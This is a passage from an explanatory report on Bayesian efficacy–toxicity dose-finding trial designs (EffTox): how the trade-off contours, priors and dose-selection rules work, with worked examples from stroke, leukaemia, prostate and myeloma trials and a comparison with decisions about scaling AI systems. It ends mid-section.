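# Efficacy–toxicity dose-finding designs as a model for AI scaling decisions

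## Why some drug trials weigh benefit against harm, and what this has to do with AI

A dose-finding trial is an early study in people that tests a new treatment at several doses to learn which one to carry into larger trials. In most of these trials, investigators look only at harm. They raise the dose until side effects become too frequent, then recommend the highest dose that patients tolerated. In a smaller family of designs, investigators also count the patients who benefit, and they choose each new dose by weighing the probability of benefit against the probability of harm. *Dose-Finding Based on Efficacy–Toxicity Trade-Offs* (Thall and Cook, 2004) introduced EffTox, the best known of these designs. Companies and governments face a similar choice when they decide whether to build or release a more powerful AI system. They can consider only whether the risk is low enough, or also whether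 the benefit justifies it.

### How a dose-finding trial works

Drug developers conventionally test a new treatment in phases. Phase I looks for an acceptably safe dose, phase II checks whether that dose does enough good to be worth pursuing, and phase III is a large randomised trial to confirm the benefit. *Bayesian Adaptive Dose-Finding Based on Efficacy and Toxicity* (Thall, 2012), a review of the field, puts the usual size of a phase I trial at about 12 to 30 patients. Investigators treat them in cohorts of one to three people who all receive the same dose, and choose the next cohort's dose after seeing how the last one fared. This method is slow, and investigators would learn more by assigning patients at random across all the doses. Researchers can do that with animals, but with people they are afraid of giving someone an overdose.

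Before the first patient arrives, the investigators define a harmful outcome, called toxicity, and a beneficial one, called efficacy. Each either happens to a patient or does not. In cancer trials, toxicity usually means a severe adverse event, which the review *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* puts at grade 3 or higher on a scale where grade 5 is death. Efficacy might mean that a tumour has shrunk by half. In a stroke trial that Thall and Cook use as an example, toxicity covered bleeding inside the skull, other severe reactions to the treatment and death within 48 hours, while efficacy meant that blood was flowing again at 24 hours without any of those events. Statisticians write πT and πE for the probabilities of toxicity and efficacy at a given dose, both of which are unknown when the trial starts.

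The traditional way to choose doses is the 3+3 rule, which O'Quigley and Zohar (2006) describe in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*. Three patients receive the lowest dose. If all three tolerate it, the next three receive the next dose up, and so on. Escalation ends when two or more patients at a dose suffer toxicity. The investigators then recommend the highest dose below that one at which no more than one of six patients suffered toxicity. O'Quigley and Zohar call this rule "memoryless" because each decision uses only the results at the current dose.

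Their preferred alternative, the continual reassessment method, fits a single curve to the data from all the patients so far. In their worked example, the target toxicity rate was 20%. After nine patients, doses 1 and 2 had produced no toxicities in three patients each, and dose 3 had produced two in three. The fitted curve gave estimated toxicity rates of 15% for dose 2 and 32% for dose 3, so the tenth patient received dose 2. By the sixteenth patient, the estimate for dose 2 was 21%, compared with the true value of 22% set for the example, but the 90% confidence interval still ran from 7% to 39%.

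EffTox is also Bayesian, so every patient's results update its estimates. The investigators start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about an unknown quantity before the trial. As results come in, they update it, and the updated distribution is called the posterior. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) explains that a prior can be thought of as a number of imaginary earlier patients added to the real ones. In an example from Thall, the prior for toxicity at some dose averages 25% and carries the weight of about one patient. If one of six patients then has a toxicity, the posterior averages about 18%, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 1% and 51%. Thall calls it "nonsense" to announce on such evidence that the trial has determined the right dose. Any rule that relies on a few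 cohorts has this problem, including rules that count benefit.

### Why the highest tolerable dose looked like the best one

Most phase I trials seek the maximum tolerated dose, which is the highest dose whose probability of toxicity stays at or below a chosen target. They don't consider efficacy when finding this dose. O'Quigley and Zohar give 20–30% as the typical target. Outsiders may find it odd to aim for a dose that seriously harms about a quarter of the people who take it, and even odder to ignore whether it helps them.

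Phase I methods were developed around chemotherapy, which works by killing cells. A higher dose kills more of the tumour but also does more damage to the patient, so investigators expected benefit and harm to rise together. O'Quigley and Zohar report that oncologists commonly treated toxicity as a surrogate for efficacy, because they thought a dose that made nobody ill was probably too weak to help. Under that assumption, it makes sense to choose the highest dose patients can tolerate. If efficacy always rises with dose, that dose is also the most effective tolerable one, and investigators can find it without measuring efficacy.

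Many newer drugs block a particular molecule or stimulate the immune system instead of killing cells directly. Once the target is fully blocked, a larger dose may add no benefit. Thall writes that for these drugs the premise behind nearly all the toxicity-based methods can be "just plain wrong". Khan, Yap and colleagues (2013) faced this problem when planning the leukaemia trial described in *Practical implementation of an adaptive phase I/II design in chronic myeloid leukaemia*. They expected the efficacy of their drug combination to rise to a maximum and then level off, so they judged toxicity-only designs unsuitable and used EffTox.

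The invented figures below show what can go wrong. Suppose they are the true probabilities for a drug whose efficacy levels off after dose 2, and the investigators have set a toxicity target of 30%.

| Dose | Efficacy (πE) | Toxicity (πT) | Extra responses per 100 patients, against the dose below | Extra toxicities per 100 patients, against the dose below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | – | – |
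| 2 | 50% | 10% | 30 | 5 |
| 3 | 52% | 18% | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 53% | 29% | 1 | 11 |

The maximum tolerated dose is dose 4. Out of every 100 patients, it helps three more than dose 2 does and harms 19 more. Someone could still prefer dose 4 if a response meant a cure and a toxicity meant an unpleasant week. The choice depends on the exchange rate, which is the extra probability of harm a person accepts for a given gain in the probability of benefit. To choose dose 4 over dose 2, a doctor would have to accept more than six additional toxicities for each additional response. Few would do so with the kind of toxicity that cancer trials record, but the rule for finding the maximum tolerated dose doesn't take this trade-off into account.

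Lowering the target does not fix the rule, because nobody can tell which target is right without knowing how efficacy changes with dose. A target of 10% would lead to dose 2 in this table, but only by luck. With the same target, patients taking a drug whose efficacy keeps rising steeply through doses 3 and 4 would lose a large benefit for a modest reduction in harm. Thall calls the failure to explore a higher dose a "scientific, medical, and ethical disaster" when the chosen dose does not work and the higher one would have worked at acceptable risk, and he counts this among the strongest reasons for choosing doses on both efficacy and toxicity. Investigators nearly always record efficacy in phase I, but then leave it out of the decision.

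The software paper *crm12comb* reports that phase I trials still generally aim to find the maximum tolerated dose, but that researchers increasingly merge phases I and II. The US Food and Drug Administration has pushed in the same direction with Project Optimus, an initiative that *TrialDesignBench* (2026), a paper on AI and trial design, presents as a fundamental break with the traditional approach.

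### How benefit entered the rule

In an early example, *Simulation as a design tool for phase I/II clinical trials* (Martin, Gooley and colleagues, 1994) describes planning a bone marrow transplantation trial in which any change of dose that reduced the risk of one complication increased the risk of another. The team simulated candidate dose-finding rules under three scenarios for how the two risks might vary with dose, some with several acceptable doses and some with none. Their first set of rules looked reasonable but performed badly, so they revised it and tried again. Without the simulations, they would have used the bad rules in the real trial. Thall and Cook, who cite this paper under Gooley's name, credit it as perhaps the first to consider two dose-outcome curves at once. Simulating a design before using it has since become normal practice.

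Thall and Russell (1998) used the two curves in a Bayesian rule for choosing doses. A physician sets a minimum for efficacy and a maximum for toxicity, and a dose stays in use as long as it has a reasonable posterior probability of meeting each limit. The next cohort receives whichever remaining dose is most likely to exceed the efficacy minimum. The stroke trial began under this rule, with a minimum efficacy of 50% and a maximum toxicity of 10%. To stay in use, a dose needed more than a 10% probability of meeting each limit.

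Thall and Cook summarise two other approaches. In *Dose-Finding Designs for HIV Studies*, O'Quigley, Hughes and Fenton (2001) have investigators first settle on an acceptable level of toxicity, starting from a low target that they may later raise, and then test whether enough patients succeed without toxicity. Braun (2002), working on stem cell transplantation, set target probabilities for toxicity and disease progression and gave each cohort the dose whose estimated probabilities were closest to that pair. This allows some trade-off, since a dose can miss the target on either outcome, but it does not require anyone to state how much toxicity a given gain is worth.

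Thall and Cook made that statement the basis of the design. They asked the physician to name several pairs of efficacy and toxicity probabilities that seemed equally desirable, drew a curve through them, and used the curve to score every dose. They kept the two limits from 1998 but waived the efficacy limit for the lowest untried dose, which only has to look safe enough, because a low early estimate of efficacy could otherwise stop investigators from ever trying a dose that works. Their model also allows one patient to have both a response and a toxicity, and allows efficacy to fall at high doses.

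The practical difference between the rules is clearest in one of the scenarios that Thall and Cook simulated for the stroke trial, where the 1998 rule was weakest. All five doses were safe, with toxicity between 1% and 3%, and efficacy rose from 52% at the lowest dose to 86% at the highest. Over 5,000 simulated trials, the 1998 rule almost never selected the top dose. In 63% of trials it selected the middle dose, which had 71% efficacy. The rule scored a dose by how certain it was that its efficacy exceeded 50%, so once the data made this almost certain for the middle dose, a better dose could hardly score higher. The new rule selected the top dose in 54% of trials, and in 94% when Thall and Cook also replaced the older probability model with a more flexible one, so some of the improvement came from the model. Based on such simulations, the stroke trial's safety monitoring board approved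 a switch to the new method partway through the trial.

The trial's goal is therefore to find the dose with the best score. The paper *trialr* (2019), which describes software for running EffTox, calls this the "optimum biological dose" to distinguish it from the maximum tolerated dose. The two can be the same, as they might be with an old-fashioned chemotherapy drug. But in the table above, anyone willing to accept one toxicity for each extra response would pick dose 2, which is two levels below the maximum tolerated dose.

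### The question for AI

AI developers also scale up in steps. A scaling step is a company's decision to train a more capable AI system, or to give an existing one wider use or access. Should a scaling step go ahead because its risk is below a fixed ceiling, or because its expected benefit justifies its risk?

The first answer has the more developed literature. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses thresholds that state directly how much risk is too much. Such a threshold might require that a new system not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper describes these thresholds as principled but hard to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and advises companies to rely mainly on limits defined by what a system can do.

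Support for the second answer is more tentative. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, reported from a meeting on risk tiers that developers should consider benefits alongside risks, and that the benefits of advanced AI may sometimes outweigh a certain increase in risk. It added that nobody yet measures benefits well enough for a proper comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a position between the two answers. Its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defends ceilings set in advance, partly on the ground that without them decisions become ad hoc and benefits and risks are hard to weigh.

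A ceiling rules out some steps but gives a developer no reason to take the others. A developer who takes every step below the ceiling is assuming that more capability always brings more benefit, as oncologists once assumed about dose. That may be true of AI over the range that matters. It was also roughly true of chemotherapy, but oncologists kept using the rule based on it for drugs where it was false.

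A rule that considers only expected benefit can excuse any risk if the promised gain is large enough. EffTox avoids this by first excluding doses that fail its limits, then comparing benefits only among the rest. A rule for AI could also combine a ceiling on risk with a trade-off between benefit and harm, but it would be harder to find the numbers for it. In a trial, the physician decides how much added toxicity a given gain in efficacy would justify, and the same patient may be helped or harmed. A scaling step has no obvious counterpart to the physician, and it can benefit one group of people while endangering another.

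Searches of preprints and the wider web found no published proposal to govern AI scaling by an efficacy–toxicity design, so the comparison is this report's own. The existing link between the two fields is the use of AI to design trials, as in *TrialDesignBench*, which tests how well language models recommend statistical designs for 617 early-phase cancer trials. The closest thing to a proposal is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which describes a possible partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would build AI systems in stages. The partners would decide separately on each new computing cluster and each large training run, roughly every one to two years, and would continue only if the earlier stages had succeeded. This resembles treating one cohort before choosing the next dose, but it includes no rule for trading the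 probability of benefit against the probability of harm.

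## Drawing the trade-off contour

EffTox represents a physician's judgement about benefit and harm as a curve on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the probability of efficacy and the vertical axis the probability of toxicity, so every dose is a point. The best possible dose is at (1, 0), where every patient responds and nobody suffers toxicity. The curve, called a trade-off contour, joins points that the physician finds equally desirable. It slopes upwards because a dose with more toxicity has to offer more efficacy to be just as good.

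Since 2004, statisticians have changed both the formula for this curve and their advice on how to draw it. Some contours turned out to make trials stall at weak doses, which statisticians usually fix by altering the contour.

### Three questions for the physician

Thall and Cook build the curve from a physician's three answers. They first ask for the lowest probability of efficacy that the physician would find worthwhile if toxicity were impossible. An answer of 50% puts one end of the contour at (0.50, 0), or (x*, 0) in general. Then they ask for the highest probability of toxicity that would be tolerable if every patient were certain to respond, which gives the other end, (1, y*). The physician has to regard these two extremes as equally desirable. Finally, the physician names an intermediate pair of probabilities that is as desirable as either extreme. Thall and Cook plot each point as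 they get it, and report that physicians usually revise their answers once they see the curve.

The question about toxicity needs different wording when a patient cannot have both outcomes. In the stroke trial, a patient with toxicity did not count as a responder, so the two probabilities could not add up to more than 1. The question then is how much toxicity would be tolerable if every patient without toxicity responded. The physician settled on 84% efficacy with 16% toxicity, and judged this as desirable as 45% efficacy with no toxicity or 55% efficacy with 10% toxicity.

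Thall, Cook and Estey (2006) ask for the pairs in a different order in *Adaptive Dose Selection Using Efficacy-Toxicity Trade-Offs*, where they design a trial for acute myeloid leukaemia that had relapsed or resisted treatment. They start with the middle pair and then ask for the two extremes that match it. They also warn against confusing the three pairs with the prior, which the physician supplies in the same session. The prior describes what the physician expects each dose to do, whereas the pairs describe the results he or she would like to achieve.

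Brock, Billingham and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial*, drew the contour from points away from the extremes. Matchpoint tested ponatinib alongside chemotherapy in patients whose chronic myeloid leukaemia had entered its acute blast phase. The team agreed on three pairs of efficacy and toxicity rates that were roughly equal in value, then calculated where a curve through them would meet the edges of the graph. The curve met them at 39.6% efficacy with no toxicity and at 67.9% toxicity with certain efficacy, which the team rounded to 40% and 70%. This approach has some merit because no cancer physician has treated patients with a drug that never harms anyone or one that always works, so answers about such drugs don't draw on much experience.

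### From three points to a score

Thall and Cook's original curve had the form

y = a + b/x + c/x²

where x is the probability of efficacy and y the probability of toxicity. The fitting procedure chose a, b and c to bring the curve as close as possible to the physician's three points, without letting it fall as efficacy rose.

To score a dose, they plotted the average efficacy and toxicity from its current posterior as a point. They drew a straight line from the ideal corner through that point and found where the line crossed the contour. The dose's desirability was the distance from the corner to the contour along that line, divided by the distance from the corner to the dose, minus 1. A dose on the contour therefore scored 0, a dose half as far from the corner as the contour scored 1, and a dose twice as far scored −0.5.

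Cook (2006), in *Efficacy-Toxicity trade-offs based on Lp norms*, found the original curve too inflexible and pointed out that it gave no simple expression for desirability. It could also miss the physician's points slightly. His replacement passes through all three exactly:

desirability = 1 − [((1 − x)/(1 − x*))^p + (y/y*)^p]^(1/p)

The term 1 − x is how far the dose's probability of efficacy falls below 1. Dividing it by 1 − x* compares this shortfall with the largest one the physician would accept from a harmless drug. Similarly, y/y* compares the dose's toxicity with the most the physician would accept from a drug that always worked. The formula combines the two ratios into a distance from the ideal corner and subtracts it from 1. The ideal dose scores 1, a dose on the physician's contour scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Thall and colleagues point out that a negative score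 means only that a dose is less desirable than the physician's target, not that it is undesirable.

Both methods compare a dose's distance from the corner with the contour's distance in the same direction, so they would rank doses identically if the contour had the same shape. Cook's change matters because it lets p set the contour's shape. The contour is a straight line if p is 1, and part of an ellipse that climbs steeply and then levels off if p is 2. Very large values of p bring it close to a rectangle, which would amount to separate fixed limits on efficacy and toxicity, with no trade-off between them. Values below 1 bend the curve the other way, so it starts shallow and steepens.

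The physician never has to think about p, because the middle pair determines it. Call that pair (x₁, y₁), and let α = (1 − x₁)/(1 − x*) and β = y₁/y*. The middle pair lies on the contour when

α^p + β^p = 1

Both α and β are between 0 and 1, so the left-hand side falls steadily from 2 towards 0 as p increases. It therefore equals 1 at exactly one value of p. That value is 1 if the middle pair lies on the straight line between the two extremes, larger if the pair lies above the line, and smaller if it lies below.

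### The slope is the exchange rate

The slope of a trade-off contour is the physician's exchange rate between harm and benefit. *Treatment comparisons based on two-dimensional safety and efficacy alternatives in oncology trials* calls the choice of this rate a critical question when comparing treatments. A straight contour from (0.50, 0) to (1, 0.65) rises by 0.65 over a distance of 0.50, so its slope is 1.3. A physician with this contour would accept up to 13 more toxicities per 100 patients for 10 more responses.

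On a curved contour, the exchange rate depends on where the dose lies. Differentiating Cook's formula gives a slope of

(y*/(1 − x*))^p × ((1 − x)/y)^(p − 1)

When p is above 1, this slope shrinks to zero as efficacy approaches certainty. Such a contour suits a physician who would accept a lot of extra toxicity to improve a weak but safe drug, but almost none to improve a drug that already works for most patients. Some physicians may think this way, but a single middle pair that allows too much toxicity for its efficacy is enough to produce the same curve by accident.

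### The prostate cancer contours

The EffTox software tutorial from MD Anderson, the cancer centre where Thall and Cook developed EffTox, includes an example of a contour that worked poorly. The trial tested five doses in up to 39 patients with advanced prostate cancer, treated in cohorts of three starting at the lowest dose. The original contour passed through (0.50, 0), (0.70, 0.10) and (1, 0.30). The statisticians found that this design failed to escalate when higher doses had better efficacy and acceptable toxicity. They replaced the contour with one through (0.50, 0), (0.70, 0.25) and (1, 0.65), which greatly improved the design.

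For the original contour, α is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 and β is 0.10/0.30 = 0.33. With p = 1 they would add up to 0.93, a little below the required 1, so p must be slightly smaller, about 0.905. For the corrected contour, α is still 0.6 but β is 0.25/0.65 = 0.38, so p is about 0.98. Readers can check this with the open-source function documented in *Calculate the p-index for EffTox utility contours*, which uses the corrected points as its example. Both contours are nearly straight and differ mainly in steepness. Over its whole length, the original allows 6 extra toxicities for every 10 extra responses, while the corrected one allows 13.

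The table below shows scores for the five doses in one of the tutorial's simulated scenarios. The corrected scores match those in the tutorial, and the original scores come from putting the same probabilities into Cook's formula.

| Dose | Efficacy | Toxicity | Desirability, original contour | Desirability, corrected contour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | −0.62 | −0.37 |
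| 3 | 60% | 15% | −0.39 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 90% | 30% | −0.26 | 0.33 |

The choice of contour changes which dose is best. Dose 5 produces 10 more responses and 10 more toxicities per 100 patients than dose 4. To be at least as good as dose 4, a dose with 90% efficacy can have toxicity of at most about 27% under the original contour, or about 33% under the corrected one. Dose 5 has 30% toxicity, so it is worse than dose 4 under the original contour and better under the corrected one.

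This alone does not explain why the trial would get stuck at low doses, because a physician who knew the true probabilities and used the original contour would still choose dose 4. But nobody knows those probabilities during the trial, and the decision to move up depends on estimates for doses that few or no patients have received. Suppose the early estimates, invented here for illustration, are 55% efficacy and 15% toxicity for dose 3, and 65% and 24% for dose 4. On the original contour, dose 3 scores −0.50 and dose 4 scores −0.61, so the next cohort stays at dose 3. On the corrected contour, the scores are −0.14 and −0.09, so the next cohort moves up to dose 4.

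If dose 4 is as good as the table shows, treating a cohort at that dose will probably reveal it. Keeping the cohort at a lower dose provides only indirect evidence about dose 4, through the fitted curves, so the pessimistic estimate can persist for the rest of the trial. One or two chance toxicities in the first few cohorts might be enough to produce that estimate. Moving up by mistake is easier to correct, because patients at the higher dose soon show whether it is too toxic, but those patients bear the risk. A steeper contour makes investigators readier to try higher doses on little evidence, which reduces the chance of missing a good dose.

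Anyone who learned the method from the 2004 paper alone could easily miss this problem. Brock and colleagues report that the paper's illustrative example inadvertently used contours that cause it. The good results in the stroke simulations did little to reveal it, because in the scenario where the new rule most clearly beat the old one, toxicity was so low at every dose that a flat contour would also favour the top dose. Later guidance is much more explicit. *Effective sample size for computing prior hyperparameters* describes the design's performance as very sensitive to the shape of the contour, and the download page for MD Anderson's *EffTox* lists the contour as one of two elements that changed in very important ways from version 4.0.0.

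### Clinicians who disagreed with their own contour

A team at the University of Leeds recently ran into the same problem while planning a trial of four doses of a new treatment for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells (Hall, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*). Efficacy meant at least a partial response within two four-week cycles of treatment, and toxicity meant a dose-limiting side effect in the same period. The statisticians consulted the clinicians and settled on a contour through (0.40, 0), (0.60, 0.40) and (1, 0.50). In simulations, the design tended to get stuck at low doses when one of the two highest doses was best.

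The statisticians then asked the clinicians to compare pairs of points on the same contour. If the contour had captured their preferences, the clinicians would have had no reason to choose one point over the other. Instead, they strongly preferred the point further to the right, which had more efficacy and more toxicity.

The three points give a p of about 2.27, so the contours level off towards the right. Under Cook's formula, a dose with 70% efficacy and 30% toxicity is then exactly as good as one with 90% efficacy and 37% toxicity. Most people who thought the first dose acceptable would prefer the second, which gives 20 more responses per 100 patients for 7 more toxicities. The clinical team had said nothing about these two doses, and the formula calculates their relative value from answers about other doses.

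Those other doses were also a poor guide to the trial's decisions. The team wanted at least 50% efficacy and at most 40% toxicity. Two of the three points on the contour broke one of these limits, and the middle one sat exactly on the toxicity limit. Hall and colleagues suggest that asking about points inside the acceptable region would have given steeper contours and better performance, though they then developed a different way of scoring doses.

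The Leeds contour has much the same shape as several earlier ones. Thall and Cook's second example, a trial of pentostatin for graft-versus-host disease after a bone marrow transplant, used (0.15, 0), (0.25, 0.30) and (1, 0.60). The 2006 leukaemia trial used (0.20, 0), (0.60, 0.40) and (1, 0.50). The next table shows the average exchange rate on either side of the middle pair for all the contours mentioned so far.

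| Trial | Extra toxicities accepted per 10 extra responses, below the middle pair | Above the middle pair |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 10 | 2 |
| Graft-versus-host disease | 30 | 4 |
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 10 | 2.5 |
| Matchpoint | 40 | 6 |
| Leeds myeloma | 20 | 2.5 |
| Prostate cancer, original | 5 | 6.7 |
| Prostate cancer, corrected | 12.5 | 13.3 |

(The caption to the leukaemia trial's figure puts the last point at (1, 0.40) instead of (1, 0.50). That would bring the rate above the middle pair down to zero.)

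Only the prostate cancer contours have similar exchange rates on both sides of the middle pair. In the other trials, the rate drops by a factor of four or more once efficacy passes that pair. A plausible explanation is that the physicians chose a middle pair with a level of toxicity they could accept, and were then reluctant to name a much higher level even for a drug that always worked. It seems less likely that so many of them hold such a sharply divided view. In the original prostate cancer contour, the highest toxicity for a drug that always worked was 30%, the same as the trial's separate ceiling on toxicity. A physician who carries the ceiling over into this question gives an answer that sounds sensible but makes the contour too flat.

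A contour that levels off can be a problem only if it is flat in the range where the plausible doses fall. In Matchpoint, the clinicians expected efficacy between 20% and 60%, and the contour was steep throughout that range. A statistician can check the slope in the plausible range before running any simulations.

### Whose values does an adjusted contour express?

According to the tutorial, statisticians "must adjust the contour as needed" and explain the change to the physician, because it is not obvious why the physician's own contour would perform badly. Brock and colleagues report that Thall goes further, recommending that statisticians pick three points that give a reasonably steep contour instead of trying to get equally desirable points from clinicians. In the prostate cancer trial, the adjustment raised the toxicity that would be tolerable if a response were certain from 30% to 65%.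 If the original figure was a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, the statisticians replaced it with a very different one.

The best defence of revising the contour is that physicians' original answers were weak evidence of what they value. The Leeds clinicians rejected their contour as soon as they saw what it implied for doses they might use. Correcting it would have brought the design closer to their values. Thall and Cook expected physicians to revise their points after seeing the plot, and in 2006 Thall and colleagues added that physicians might revise them again after seeing simulation results. A physician who makes and understands these changes is still deciding how much harm a benefit is worth.

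But a statistician may also steepen a contour to make the trial explore more. The tutorial recommends the corrected prostate cancer contour partly because it rewards trying higher doses. Exploring is useful during a trial, but EffTox uses the same contour at the end to choose the dose for future patients. If the contour was steepened only to encourage exploration, those patients get a dose based on a trade-off between efficacy and toxicity that nobody endorsed. One could avoid this by using the steep contour to assign doses during the trial and the physician's contour to make the final choice.

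A contour can have surprising implications even when everyone has agreed to it. Under Matchpoint's contour, a higher dose with 60% efficacy and 30% toxicity scores 0.22, while a lower dose with 50% efficacy and 10% toxicity scores 0.16. The higher dose ranks above the lower one although it causes 20 more toxicities per 100 patients for only 10 more responses. This may well be right for people in blast phase, whose median survival is between 6.5 and 11 months, but it is a substantial judgement that is hard to see in the three efficacy–toxicity pairs used to draw the contour.

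Simulation results cannot show which contour is right. Statisticians judge a design by how often it selects the best dose, meaning the one with the highest desirability, so changing the contour can change which dose counts as correct. In the prostate cancer scenario, a trial that selected dose 4 would succeed under the original contour but narrowly miss the best dose under the corrected one. According to the tutorial, either of the top two doses would be a good choice.

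Getting stuck at dose 3 is different, because both contours rank dose 4 well above it. This suggests a way to tell technical faults from disagreements about values. If a design often misses the dose that its own contour ranks highest, the statistician has a technical problem, perhaps in the contour, the prior or the number of patients. If the design reliably finds that dose and the clinical team doesn't like it, the contour does not reflect what the team wants, and the physician should change it. For an AI scaling step, somebody would first have to decide who takes the physician's role.

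A team could also use the simulation scenarios to get better answers from the physician. Before running any simulations, the statistician would show the physician the true efficacy and toxicity of every dose in each scenario and ask which dose patients should get. The contour would have to reproduce those choices, and the statistician could adjust the design's other settings until it performed well. This takes more of the physician's time than three questions do, but the answers are about plausible doses.

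Whichever method a team uses, it should record the changes. The tutorial calls for including the final design's numerical parameters in the trial protocol, but does not call for including the points the physician originally gave. Without those points, an ethics committee reading the protocol would see that 65% toxicity was tolerable for a drug that always worked, but not that the original figure was 30%.

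## From trial data to the next dose

To rank doses with a contour, investigators need each dose's probabilities of efficacy and toxicity, which they don't know during a trial. They therefore re-estimate both probabilities for every dose after each cohort, including doses that no patient has received yet.

### Two curves and the link between them

The statistician first recodes the doses, which Thall and Cook do by taking the logarithm of each dose and subtracting the average of the logarithms. In an example from Brock and colleagues, doses of 10, 20, 30 and 50 mg become −0.85, −0.16, 0.25 and 0.76. On this scale, doubling a dose always moves it the same distance. Zero has no logarithm, and the lowest dose in the stroke trial contained none of the clot-dissolving drug under study, so Thall and Cook added 2.5 units, the smallest nonzero dose, to all five doses before taking logarithms.

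Toxicity follows a logistic curve, where x is the coded dose:

ln(πT / (1 − πT)) = μT + βT x

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of toxicity, which can take any value, while πT stays between 0 and 1. The parameter μT sets the toxicity of a dose in the middle of the scale, and βT sets how fast toxicity changes as the dose rises. Thall and Cook require βT to be positive if toxicity is known to rise with dose. In their later paper on the leukaemia trial, Thall and colleagues let βT be positive or negative, because they had seen toxicity fall with dose in a transplant trial that counted serious infections as toxicity.

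The curve for efficacy has an extra term:

ln(πE / (1 − πE)) = μE + βE1 x + βE2 x²

If βE2 is negative, efficacy can rise with dose, level off and then fall. When Thall and Cook left this term out, the method performed much worse for drugs with that pattern. With the term included, they simulated the graft-versus-host trial for a drug whose efficacy was 25%, 65%, 50% and 5% at the four doses. The design selected the best dose, the second, in 81% of runs.

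The last parameter, ψ, describes whether the patients who respond tend to be the ones who suffer toxicity. The probability that a patient has both outcomes is

πE πT + k πE (1 − πE) πT (1 − πT), where k = (e^ψ − 1) / (e^ψ + 1)

and k always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose efficacy is 50% and toxicity 20%. If the two are unrelated, ψ is 0 and 10% of patients have both. Depending on ψ, the model allows this share to be anywhere from 6% to 14%, without changing the overall rates of efficacy or toxicity. In a trial like the stroke trial, where a patient with toxicity could not count as a responder, the statistician drops ψ and fits the efficacy curve to the patients without toxicity.

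The full model therefore has six unknown numbers. For any set of values for these numbers, the model gives the probability of each patient's outcome, and the product of these probabilities measures how well those values explain the data. The software combines this product with the prior to get the posterior. Every patient's result affects the estimates at every dose because all the doses share the same two curves. Without these shared curves, investigators could not estimate anything about an untried dose, but the estimates are only as good as the assumed shapes of the curves.

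### The prior and how much it weighs

The prior comes from the physician's guesses at the efficacy and toxicity of each dose. In the prostate cancer example from MD Anderson, the guesses for the five doses were 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% for efficacy, and 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% for toxicity. The model needs a mean and a standard deviation for each of its six parameters, but physicians can't estimate parameters such as βE2 directly. A computer therefore searches for the twelve means and standard deviations that most closely reproduce the physician's guesses, with a suitable amount of uncertainty around them.

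Statisticians express that amount in patients, as the prior's effective sample size. If the prior for one probability has mean m and variance v, Thall's 2012 review approximates its effective sample size as

m(1 − m)/v − 1

and averages the result over all the doses and both outcomes. For example, a guess of 20% with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points has an effective sample size of about 0.9. The guess then counts for slightly less than one patient, and a single cohort of three at that dose easily outweighs it.

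In 2004, Thall and Cook allowed each prior to carry the weight of roughly two patients at most. MD Anderson later recommended aiming for a weight, or effective sample size, between 0.5 and 1.5, and reported that about 0.9 often works well. The method in *Effective sample size for computing prior hyperparameters* builds this target into the computer search. If the prior is too heavy, a trial of 36 patients may not produce enough data to correct a physician's wrong guess. A prior that is too light makes the probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, as if the physician thought that a dose would harm either almost nobody or almost everybody, and the first few patients can swing the estimates wildly.

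Even a prior that carries less information than one patient's data can influence a trial. Thall (2010), in *Bayesian Models and Decision Algorithms for Complex Early Phase Clinical Trials*, warns that the prior always has consequences in early-phase trials, however uninformative it looks, and advises checking what the design would do after various possible results in the first cohort. *Calibration of Priors for Bayesian Model‐Based Dose‐Finding Trial Designs With Joint Outcomes* shows how large the consequences can be in a simulated trial, using a design related to EffTox and built on the continual reassessment method. The highest of the five doses was the best, with 20% toxicity and a 63% response rate. It was admissible throughout the trial under one prior, but under another it did not count as safe until the sixth cohort had enrolled, bringing the total to 18 of the 39 patients.

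### The decision after each cohort

With the model and prior in place, the trial runs as follows.

1. The physician chooses a starting dose, and the first cohort receives it.
2. When the cohort's outcomes are in, the statistician updates the posterior for every dose.
3. The statistician tests each dose against the two admissibility limits. To pass, a dose must have a probability above pE that its efficacy exceeds the minimum, and a probability above pT that its toxicity is below the maximum. These two cut-off probabilities are usually 0.10.
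4. The statistician uses the contour to score each admissible dose. The next cohort receives the dose with the highest desirability, except that investigators may not skip an untried dose on the way up.
5. If no dose is admissible, the investigators stop the trial and recommend none. Otherwise they continue until they reach the planned number of patients, and recommend the admissible dose with the highest desirability.

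The starting dose does not have to be the lowest. Thall and colleagues found that physicians often listed the starting dose as the lowest dose. When asked what they would do if it proved too toxic, the physicians said they would add lower doses and restart the trial. The statisticians now ask physicians to include those lower doses from the start.

Published versions of the rule against skipping doses differ. The 2004 paper forbids skipping only when the dose is going up. The 2006 paper and the *trialr* software also forbid it on the way down, which can delay a move to a much safer dose. The rule also depends on sensible spacing between doses. Thall's 2010 paper notes that going from 400 to 800 mg may be unsafe even if the trial includes no dose in between.

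Step 2 can hold up a trial because the investigators have to wait for outcomes. Thall recommends a "look ahead" rule, which lets the investigators treat the next patient immediately if none of the possible results for patients still under observation would change the next dose. But if toxicity can take three months to appear and six patients arrive each month, the investigators will have treated about 18 patients before the first result is complete. Thall considers any adaptive rule virtually useless in that situation unless the investigators slow recruitment or change the outcome they measure.

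### Why the lowest untried dose skips the efficacy test

Thall and Cook excuse one dose from the efficacy test in step 3: the lowest untried dose above the starting dose.

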